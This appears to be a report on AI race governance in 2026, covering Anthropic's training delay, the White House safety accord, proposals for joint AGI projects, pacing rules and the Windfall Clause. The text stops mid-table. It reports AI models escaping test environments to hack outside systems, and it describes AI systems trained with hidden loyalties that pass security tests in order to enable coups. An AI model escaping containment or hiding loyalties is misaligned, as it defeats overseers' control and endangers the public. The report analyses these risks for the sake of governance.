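The proposal avoids most of the antitrust problem because Congress would impose these limits, so developers who obeyed them would not be making an agreement with one another. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new law.

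### Whether development has slowed

Anthropic has made the clearest claim to have slowed down. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on new capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later ones more capable. In the example above, with a new model every 120 days, this delay would remove about an eighth of the gain.

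These are real changes, and the transfer of staff increases safety work as well as slowing development. But they are modest compared with Amodei's own goal. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and this delay is six weeks. He also expects Anthropic to make up some of that time, though far from all of it, because smaller research projects are continuing.

News reports differed on what Anthropic had announced. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) described a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, so a pause probably cost it less than it would have cost a company with an ageing product. *Anthropic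 hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or simply thought a short delay would not hurt the business.

Other evidence suggests that development has stayed fast. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and by November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was evaluating its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In early November, one group found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

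Neither the releases nor the group's finding proves that the companies ignored the call. Developers had probably started work on the autumn's models before 12 September, so those models are weak evidence of what the companies decided afterwards. Anthropic could also have been developing AI twice as fast as the year before and still have been holding back, if it could have gone three times as fast. The July signatories meant this kind of slowdown, and nobody can detect it by comparing release dates with those of earlier years.

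It is even harder to show that collaboration caused any of the change. Anthropic announced its delay as a voluntary, unilateral step, and no other developer is known to have matched it. OpenAI's safety cases might delay a training run, but Altman did not name any run in his statement that they had delayed. In Gan's model, even a sharp cut by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule would, and Anthropic's delay is far smaller than that cut.

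Embedded evaluators may eventually provide better evidence, because people with employee-like access could see when a company starts or postpones a training run, months before the public sees a new model. Anthropic has begun to work with some embedded evaluators.

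## The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei called for a slowdown, six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to strengthen their safety controls and let outsiders check them, but made no commitment on the speed of development. The accord is therefore a good test of what developers can achieve by cooperating on safety while they continue to race.

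"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" on the day of the signing. Bostrom uses the word for systems far more capable than people, but the accord applies to the frontier models that companies are training and selling now.

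### What the companies promised

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. More than 30 people sat at the table with Trump, but only these six signed, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Microsoft did not sign, though it develops its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

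The text is less than 400 words long. It describes four layers of protection that a company should have if it trains and deploys frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
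3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers, and ensures that the company acts on them.

If a model escapes from a test environment onto the internet, the controls should detect the escape, and the internal team should find out why the controls did not prevent it. The auditor should then check the company's explanation, and the directors should hear about the escape even if the executives would prefer to keep it quiet.

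The signatories had recently experienced several such failures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee with its own sources of information might have acted on those warnings.

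The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. These meetings could spread knowledge of how to control AI and would include SpaceX and Nvidia, which do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

### What the accord leaves out

The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked who would punish a company that ignored it, but added that companies cannot simply dismiss a voluntary code while calls for regulation are growing.

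The accord does not require companies to devote any particular amount of money, staff or computing power to safety. Each company hires its own auditor and does not have to publish the results. As in other industries, an auditor who hopes to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". The companies will indeed write standards for one another, but the remark is unfair to the auditors, who are supposed to be independent.

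The accord also sets no limit on the speed of development and does not require a company to hold back a model until it has fixed a problem. Trump was unlikely to ask for either. He said the same day that he would never stifle the technology's growth, and he described AI as a race with China in which there was no second place (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

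OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the signing. Altman said the next day that pacing sometimes meant not training a model at all. But nothing in the accord would have required OpenAI to halt the rollout.

Leaving out the speed of development made the accord safer under antitrust law, because a promise to hire auditors does not restrict what a company can sell. Gan notes that the regular meetings may still raise antitrust concerns. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair who had been suspicious of requests for an antitrust exemption, is now a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord. His involvement probably makes a federal case less likely, but it would not stop a private lawsuit like *Buist*.

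The accord does not divide the gains from AI either. Trump said the executives had also agreed to help communities near data centres by giving more money to local schools or reducing energy costs. This would spread some of the benefits, but it is not one of the accord's four commitments.

### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force and which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. The White House then announced these dates, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

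| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and check that it is keeping its promises | 31 January 2027 |

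As of 6 December, none of these dates had passed, so the main result was the timetable. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one in December and wait years for the first report.

The auditors may also lack a common standard. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which could mean that each company writes its own. An auditor could then confirm that a company follows its rules without judging whether the rules are good enough. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could help, since its intended tasks include certifying auditors.

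Even a company that meets every deadline may not do much more safety work than before. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. Anthropic, for instance, had committed on 12 September to embedded evaluators. Finding out what the accord has added would require knowing which teams and tests the companies would not have paid for without it.

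### Why audits would not slow Gan's race

Gan applies the model of three racing laboratories to the accord, and concludes that the audits can lower the risk of catastrophe but will not slow development. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Audits do not change what a laboratory gains by finishing earlier, so it still accepts a month of delay only if the added safety is worth at least 8.25%.
2. More safety work makes development less dangerous. A month of delay then has less danger to remove, and at the old speed it is no longer worth 8.25%.
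3. The laboratory therefore speeds up. It stops when the extra danger makes a delay worth 8.25% again, or when it has no more computing power to put into research.

The accord doesn't require companies to spend more on safety, so Gan tests a much stronger measure that forces every laboratory to put a fixed share of its computing power into safety research:

| Share for safety | Share racing laboratories put into capability research | Probability of catastrophe when racing | Probability under a common rule |
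|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast, because each additional unit of computing power adds less knowledge than the last. If the laboratories kept 50% of their computing power for capability research, the probability of catastrophe would be about 46% under Gan's formulas. Their extra speed cancels about a quarter of the improvement from the larger safety share. Most of the remaining danger would exist even if the laboratories didn't speed up, because their original pace was already fast.

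### How much depends on the assumptions

The conclusion that the accord won't slow the race follows almost directly from the model's assumption that only arrival dates, not audit results, affect a laboratory's chance of winning the prize. In reality, customers might refuse to buy an AI model that had failed an audit, or insurers might charge its developer more, as the nuclear industry's insurer does with badly run plants. Finishing early with an unsafe AI model would then be worth less. The accord doesn't create such consequences, though they would be more likely if the companies published their audits.

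The model probably exaggerates how much laboratories would speed up. Its laboratories earn nothing from serving customers, so they lose nothing by moving the computing power used for that into research, whereas real companies need the revenue. But this affects only the difference between 46% and 53.6%, and even 46% is more than ten times the probability under a common rule.

A more important limitation is that the model cannot measure how well the audits work. It treats safety work as a share of computing power, but an auditor may prevent a disaster by noticing one serious fault that the company's staff missed. The benefit of audits could be larger than modelled, or close to zero if the auditors see little.

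If auditors reported how much computing power each company used for capability research, they could also help developers hold back together, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. Under the accord, however, auditors check safety controls, and rivals have no right to see the auditors' findings.

The 75% starting point comes from a scenario, so the fall to 53.6% is not a forecast of what the accord will achieve. The claim that safety work and speed are separate choices is better supported. Even if Congress turned all four layers into law, each company would still decide how fast to develop AI.

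### Supporters and critics

The accord's supporters see it as a way to set a common minimum standard without stopping innovation. Zuckerberg argued that several layers of auditing and controls would help convince the public that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Huang said trust and innovation do not conflict, because companies earn trust through safety. This resembles Brundage's view that safety can pay for itself. If Huang is right, however, the companies would have taken many of these measures without an accord.

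Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety methods. That freedom is useful while nobody knows the best way to control a highly capable model, because a detailed law might lock in a poor test. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also argued for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

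The signatories acknowledged in the accord that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. If they keep their promises, lawmakers will have working examples to copy and some idea of the cost. Amodei called the accord "a start" and said people were still discussing how to deal with the risks. David Sacks seemed to think the job was largely done. He wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" and compared the meeting to Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference where 44 countries planned postwar economic cooperation. That conference set up lasting institutions with obligations for their members, which the accord has not done.

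Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. He pointed to the recent hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. Barbry considered the audit the accord's strongest tool but doubted that it would prevent such incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in "the race dynamics" that lead developers to make unsafe decisions. Those dynamics are the cause of the danger in Gan's model, and the accord does not address them.

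Other governments had already called for stronger measures. On 21 September more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, issued a declaration asking for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models. The United States, Britain, China, France and Russia did not sign it.

The accord's costs could become a problem for smaller developers. If an audit cost $5 million, it would equal a little over an hour of OpenAI's reported revenue, but a tenth of the annual revenue of a company that takes in $50 million. Only the six signatories have promised to pay for audits so far, so the accord does not burden anyone else. That could change if Congress extended the same requirements to every developer without a small-company exemption like the one in California's law. This is a version of Ferguson's worry about large companies that ask for regulation.

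Smaller laboratories have already complained about another arrangement between the government and the largest companies. In August the administration agreed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others on a voluntary framework for government reviews of frontier models, but did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The accord improves on this because its text is public, but the six signatories will develop the detailed standards at their own meetings. If those standards become law, competitors will have to follow rules they had no part in writing.

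## Proposals for a single joint AI project

The White House accord left its signatories competing. Merging rival developers into a joint project would stop them competing, but it could also leave one organisation in control of the most powerful technology in the world. Nobody has set up such a project yet, so the evidence comes from written proposals, a satellite organisation founded in 1964, and arguments about how governments and developers would behave.

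### Four designs

Supporters of a joint project often call for a "CERN for AI". European governments founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. They pay for it roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on its council. CERN publishes its results. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, considers two versions of a CERN for AI, one run by Western allies and one open to the whole world.

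*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes further and proposes a project that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, outlines an "Intelsat for AGI" in its note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), modelled on the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Bostrom's own proposal, Open Global Investment, would leave AGI to one or more companies whose shares people and governments all over the world could buy.

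| | CERN for AI | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | Member governments | Member governments | Governments, companies and individuals, with 52% for the United States | Anyone who buys shares |
| Who votes | Each country equally, if it copies CERN | No rules proposed | Countries, in proportion to their stakes | Shareholders, some with far more votes per share than others |
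| Who gets access | Everyone, if it publishes as CERN does | Members, once results pass a safety check | Members, and other countries that stop training frontier models | Paying customers, within limits set by the company and governments |
| What others may build | Anything, unless a separate treaty forbids it | Nothing above a limit on computing power | Nothing above a higher limit without permission | Whatever the host government allows |

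A CERN for AI would add another competitor to the race if the existing companies carried on. In the more dangerous cases of the 2013 race model, an extra team raises the risk. Bostrom doubts that governments would currently agree to a version that could gain a commanding lead. He also thinks the project would be slow to set up, and hard to protect from spies because its staff would come from many countries.

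### How the designs would work

MAGIC's members would ban anyone else from training a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 20 times as much computing power to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Cloud computing companies, which already keep track of large jobs, would refuse to run any above the limit, and governments would later control the trade in AI chips. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans, would remain legal.

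The project's researchers would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. They would then move on to slightly stronger models. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

Intelsat had a commercial side that CERN lacks. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States founded it with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested money and received satellite service and a financial return, while private companies built the satellites under contract. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5%, which it could not get without some European support. On some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell after 60 days to 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan,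 so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them. Intelsat reached every continent within five years.

An Intelsat for AGI would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others make essential parts of the chip supply chain. One or more AI companies would develop AGI under contract.

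The other founders would need protection against the United States, which could seize the project once it had AGI. Forethought therefore proposes putting half the data centres in other founding countries and giving every founder's leaders access to switches that shut data centres down. The project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, and nobody could use a model unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

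To keep one country from misusing such a switch, Bostrom suggests that each country regularly send the data centres a signed message, and that the data centres run only while they receive enough of these. If nine countries hold keys and the data centres need four messages, at least six countries must withhold theirs to stop them.

Bostrom's Open Global Investment model relies on ordinary company law, which is familiar and available immediately. The host government could block unsafe products but would promise not to nationalise the company. Foreign investors, including those in rival countries, would have something to lose from sabotage or a reckless race. Bostrom leaves open whether there would be one company or several, but only the single-company version is a joint project. In that version, the company could buy its competitors, and the US government could agree not to enforce antitrust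 law against it.

A widely owned project could still be controlled by its founders. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. If founders' shares were 1% of the total, the founders would have about 91% of the votes.

The gains would also be very unequal, because people without savings cannot buy shares. Bostrom compares the designs using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He puts the coefficient for world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. A project that belonged equally to all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, because it would exclude 95.8% of humanity. Open Global Investment therefore does slightly better on this measure. Taxes on the company's profits could spread the gains further.

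### What a merger could gain

Members of a joint project would have no reason to race one another, and a project with a worldwide monopoly would have no competitors. In Gan's model, a single owner would choose the same speed as the common rule, because it would bear the whole loss from a disaster and could not lose the prize by waiting. This is the most favourable case for merging, because it assumes that no competitor remains outside the project.

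If competitors remain, the project can use its lead to take more time over safety. Suppose two American companies are six months ahead of the nearest foreign developer but only two weeks ahead of each other. If they stay separate, the leader can spend two weeks on extra safety tests before it loses first place, whereas a merged project can spend six months. Forethought thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable once AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

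Pooling staff should also spread knowledge of how to control AI, at least within the project. Safety researchers who now work for rivals would study the same unreleased models and see one another's failed experiments. Some who would refuse to work on AGI for the United States alone might join an international project. A larger safety budget is less certain. Safety is MAGIC's main purpose, and an Intelsat for AGI would adopt safety rules by a two-thirds vote, but neither design reserves a fixed share of its money for safety work.

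Better security is another common argument for merging. Governments could concentrate their protection on one project, and MAGIC's researchers would work on computers with no internet connection, undergo background checks and face prison for leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep a secret. The project stayed secret from the public, but Klaus Fuchs, one of its physicists, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design.

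In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson are also less confident about security. A single project would be a more valuable target, so foreign governments would try harder to break in, and perhaps sooner. If it were very large, it might have as many people and buildings to protect as several smaller projects. Governments could also require strong security from separate companies.

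### Why a merger might speed up the race

Pooled computing power could bring AGI sooner. Forethought wants the joint project to fund training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times as large as they would otherwise be. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a run 3 times as large comes about 10 months early, and one 10 times as large comes about 20 months early. The project would have to pause for that long to return to the original schedule.

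Forethought accepts this in exchange for a larger lead and more control over when to stop. This fits Bostrom's preference for pausing late better than Amodei's for slowing down early. But the project also has to use its lead to pause. Hadshar and Davidson warn that if governments merge their companies to beat China, they may find it politically difficult to slow down at the crucial moment. They also think bureaucracy and less innovation might make a merged project slower than separate companies, in which case it might have no lead to use.

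A rival outside the project could respond by racing harder. China might merge its own AI companies, steal more American technology, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of advanced chips. If China merged its companies more efficiently than the West did, the Western lead would shrink.

A Western project may be riskier than its supporters assume. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American attempt to get there first could itself start a race. Like Katzke and Futerman, they fear that such a race could lead to war as well as poor safety.

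Intelsat's history is only mildly reassuring. The Soviet Union set up a competing network, Intersputnik, in 1971, and it stayed small. But a satellite network could not threaten a country's survival, so the Soviet Union could accept falling behind. Under Forethought's proposal, the project would invite China to join and would offer money and access to any country that stopped training frontier models. China would have to decide whether to rely on those promises from a project in which the United States held most of the votes.

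A single project would also have no competitor to look for its mistakes with tests like those that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025. Hadshar and Davidson add that companies publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their competitors. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a compromise.

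However, having more projects also creates more chances of a disaster. If four projects each had an independent 10% chance of losing control of an AI system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 34%. A single project would be safer even if the lack of outside criticism doubled its risk to 20%. Several projects would be safer only if competition made each of them much more careful, or if a failure at one were small enough for the others to contain.

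### How one project could concentrate power

Hadshar and Davidson object mainly that a single Western project would have far more power than any one of several competitors. They identify three ways this could happen.

A merger removes the rivals that push a developer to hurry, but those rivals also restrain it. A competing laboratory has the expertise to recognise misconduct in AI development and a commercial reason to expose it. Few judges, journalists or members of parliament have that expertise.

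A merger also reduces everyone else's access to advanced AI. Companies now sell their best models partly because customers would otherwise go to a competitor. A single project could keep its best model for itself and sell a weaker one at a high price. A government trying to regulate the project might then have to rely on advice from a model the project chose to sell it, while the project used a much better one.

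Finally, the project would become closely tied to the government, since a US president can pay more attention to one project than to five. The project would gain access to the state's resources, and the government would be less able to act as an independent check on it.

Hadshar and Davidson fear that in the worst case a small group could use this power to take permanent control of the country. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar explain how in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who attempt a coup have always needed the cooperation of many others. The coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the parliament building. Advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

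- AI workforces loyal to a few leaders. A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the person in charge, so nobody is left to refuse an illegal order.
- Hidden loyalties. The leaders of an AI project secretly train its systems to serve them. Military robots built this way could pass every security test and carry out a coup once the army had deployed them.
- Exclusive access. A few senior people have sole use of systems that surpass everyone else at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking. They use these systems to gain power until they can take control.

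A single project would make all of these easier. If it had no competitor of similar ability, the people defending the government would have no comparable AI to help them. Fewer independent experts could discover a hidden loyalty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted supplier cannot control everything. After a full merger, there would be only one supplier.

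A merger would also remove veto points, the people or bodies whose refusal can stop a decision. Suppose a president wants an AI system that identifies and harasses political opponents. If four companies were developing AI, one might agree, but employees, directors and safety teams at the other three could refuse, warn the public or help the victims defend themselves. In a single project, the president might need to win over only the director. If AI systems had replaced most of the staff, few people inside would be left to object.

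Governments could make a joint project less dangerous by requiring it to let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and to publish its risk assessments, and by banning it from political lobbying. But a project that became powerful enough could ignore these rules. Competition is harder to ignore, because a company that stops selling its best models loses customers to one that continues.

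Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain. Their conclusion depends on two judgements that others may not share. They think the chance of disaster from misaligned AI is below 10%, whereas the probability of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario is 75%. They also think governments could feasibly regulate the harmful effects of a race between Western companies. This second judgement looks more optimistic two years later, because the United States still has no federal law that limits how fast companies develop AI.

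The Intelsat proposal, from the same research group, tentatively supports an international project. This conflicts less with Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion than it seems to, because they are mainly worried about a project closely tied to one government. An Intelsat for AGI would give other governments votes and shutdown switches, and one of its main aims is to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence.

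### Whether several developers would be safer

Several companies under one government might concentrate power almost as much as a single project. Bostrom lists ways the US government already controls private weapons makers. It is their main customer, decides who may see secret work, places its own staff in their factories, and can order them to put its needs first. If it used these powers over four AI companies, having separate owners might do little to spread power.

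A cartel could be just as harmful as a merger, though it would probably be less stable unless the government enforced it. If all the leading laboratories agreed to keep their best models to themselves, outsiders would have no more access than under a merger. Companies can sustain an agreement without merging, as the German carmakers that coordinated the size of their tanks did for five years. But each AI company in a cartel could earn a great deal by breaking the agreement and selling its best model, whereas a department of a merged project would gain nothing by doing so.

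Competition may also end without a merger, because once AI can do most AI research, the leading company could improve its models so quickly that its rivals can no longer compete. Keeping developers separate therefore protects against concentrated power only if none of them gets too far ahead. Hadshar and Davidson suggest ways to preserve competition, such as requiring the leader to sell its competitors any model trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best one, after adjusting for better algorithms.

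According to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a government can take control of a company that is becoming too powerful, but nobody can do the same to a government-led project. Other countries could threaten war or withhold the equipment needed to make chips. Adding members to a joint project strengthens the checks inside it but makes these outside threats less effective, because a coalition would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer potential opponents outside.

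A joint project's internal rules could matter a great deal. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI improves itself quickly enough. The project's voting rules would then serve as that government's constitution.

### What would keep a joint project in check

MAGIC and the Intelsat for AGI differ in membership, voting, access, transparency and timing, which largely determine whether a joint project would share power or concentrate it.

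A broad membership gives more governments a say and leaves fewer rivals outside. MAGIC would be open to every country, and Hausenloy and colleagues hope both the United States and China would lead it. Members would all join the ban, but for security only a small, vetted group would work on the most advanced systems. Most member countries would therefore have to trust what that group told them. The Intelsat for AGI would start with nine wealthy democracies. China could join later, but without a founder's power over the switches and the encrypted models. Forethought admits this is unfair to most of the world's population, but doubts that the United States would accept China as a founder.

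MAGIC's biggest gap is that it has no voting rules. Its members would have to decide whether a model was safe enough to use and how to divide the gains. Until they agree on how to vote, nobody can tell whether one country would dominate.

In the Intelsat for AGI, the United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give an AI system or when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the approval of six of the nine founders. But the draft treaty that accompanies the proposal leaves out the founders' approval, which could remove the main check on the United States. Companies could buy up to 23% of the project's shares but could not vote. If they bought the full 23%, countries would hold the other 77%, and the US stake of 52% could give it about 68% of the votes, enough to make every major decision alone. If the treaty also required the founders'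 approval, the United States would need the support of at least five other countries.

Giving outsiders access to a joint project's AI makes it harder for a few people to use AI that nobody else can match. MAGIC would first share scientific results, such as new medicines, which cost little to pass on. It would give access to powerful general systems later, and only if it judged them safe. The Intelsat for AGI would sell restricted access to members and to other countries that obeyed its limit on training. It would also reserve 10% of its shares for countries in good standing, so many countries that had invested nothing would benefit. Hadshar and Davidson describe a more restrained project, which would only train and test basic models and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies. Those companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them.

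Secrecy that protects a joint project from theft can also hide abuse within it. MAGIC's researchers would work in separate groups and face prison for revealing classified information, so someone who discovered a hidden loyalty might be unable to warn anyone outside. The Intelsat for AGI has a milder version of this problem, because a founding country can shut down a data centre if it suspects a coup, but it needs a reason for suspicion. Inspectors from each founding country, with the right to test models and interview staff, would make this shutdown power more useful.

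The last condition is timing. Governments are more likely to accept limits on their power before anyone knows who will win, as Bostrom argued in 2014. The founders of Intelsat reached a quick agreement in 1964 by promising to negotiate a permanent one later. That agreement, in 1973, capped the US share of votes at 40%. The draft treaty for an Intelsat for AGI copies this approach and requires permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

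The five-year delay did little harm with satellites, because the United States still needed other countries to use the network and build ground stations. After AGI, it might not need other countries. It could use that time to develop new chips and models under its own control, and then refuse to give up its majority. The founders would therefore do better to agree on permanent limits before the project builds AGI.

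MAGIC would do more to reduce haste than the Intelsat for AGI, because its ban is stricter and its researchers would stop whenever they could not prove a model safe. The Intelsat for AGI has a more complete plan for keeping power in check, if the founders' approval is part of the treaty. Both would be safer if independent experts could examine the most advanced systems and report to all the members.

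### Slowing down without merging

Governments could also limit the speed of development while leaving the companies separate. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which appeared about a week after the July 2026 letter from AI employees, sets out four kinds of rule for the United States:

- A temporary pause. Companies may not improve their most capable models. The government could enforce this by making them use all their computing power to serve customers.
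- Minimum shares of computing power. Each company has to use, for example, 70% to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making AI more capable.
- A delay before companies use new models for AI research, perhaps nine months. This is much longer than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed in November.
- A limit on risk. Independent assessors estimate the danger that each company creates, and the company has to stay below a threshold, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

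The minimum shares would avoid two dangers of a merger. Customers could still choose between companies, and the 70% rule would prevent developers from reserving most of their computing power for themselves. The rule would also prevent them from moving computing power from customers to capability research, a shift that weakened the safety requirement in Gan's model.

Regulators would have to tell safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results of the work they count as safety research, along with most of the code. A company that counted capability research as safety research would then pay for the work and give the results to its competitors. The rule would also spread knowledge of how to control AI, though companies might avoid experiments that revealed how their best models work.

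A limit on risk is more flexible, because a company could move faster when it had strong evidence of safety. But the example threshold is high, since three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together reach about a 40% chance of catastrophe in 17 months. Estimates of risk are also partly subjective, so a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Minimum shares would leave less room for this because they apply equally to every company.

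These rules would apply only in the United States, so they would not stop a foreign rival. But AI Futures Project expects the rules to slow Chinese companies somewhat, because those companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. It would still prefer an international agreement, as soon as possible.

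## The Windfall Clause and other promises to share profits

Developers can share the gains from AI without merging, by promising in advance to give away part of their profits. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that a company could adopt a "windfall clause". Its shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and anything above that would go to humanity.

### Why rivals might agree to share

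Bostrom's argument for expecting such promises starts from how much there is to gain. Most people value their first million dollars much more than their thousandth million, so even a small share of an enormous gain would give them most of what they want. They would prefer a guaranteed small share to a slim chance of everything.

Suppose ten developers are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and the winner will earn $10 trillion. Without an agreement, each has a 10% chance of getting the $10 trillion. If they agree to split it equally, each gets $1 trillion whoever wins. Each developer's expected earnings are the same either way, but splitting removes the risk of getting nothing, so all ten have a reason to sign. Once one developer has a 70% chance of winning, its expected earnings without an agreement are $7 trillion, and it has much less reason to accept $1 trillion. This is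 why Bostrom expected agreement to be easiest early on.

The argument works less well for companies than for individuals. A founder with a grand project may always want more money. An investor who owns shares in all ten developers will profit whoever wins, and so gains little from the bargain. People who own no shares need the insurance most, but they have no part in the negotiations. Ten developers could follow this reasoning and still divide the whole $10 trillion among themselves. To include everyone else, Bostrom relies on his common good principle, a moral norm that superintelligence should serve all of humanity.

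### Developers, customers and everyone else

"Spreading the benefits" can mean sharing them among developers, with customers or with the public, and an agreement to share them among developers can hurt customers and the public.

Suppose two companies each sell an AI subscription to 50 million people for $20 a month, and each subscription costs $15 to provide. Their combined profit is $500 million a month. They then agree to pool their profits and split them equally. Neither now gains much by winning the other's customers, so they raise the price to $30. Twenty million people cancel, and the remaining 80 million pay $800 million a month more. The combined profit rises to $1.2 billion a month. If the companies gave a tenth of it to charity, the public would get $120 million, far less than customers had lost.

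In *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), the US Supreme Court upheld a ruling against two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, that had set prices together and pooled their profits. Pooling profits reduces the reward for beating a rival, which makes developers less likely to rush but also less likely to offer customers a better deal. Customers also wait longer for better models when developers slow down together.

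Strong competition among AI developers benefits customers by lowering prices, but it may leave profits too small for a promise to share them to be worth much to anyone else.

### How the Windfall Clause works

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, turned Bostrom's suggestion into a proposal for a binding contract. A company that signs it must donate part of its profits if they ever reach an unprecedented share of world output. The rates work like income tax bands, with each rate applying only to the profit within its band:

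| Annual profit before tax, as a share of world output | Share of that part the company gives away |
|---|---|
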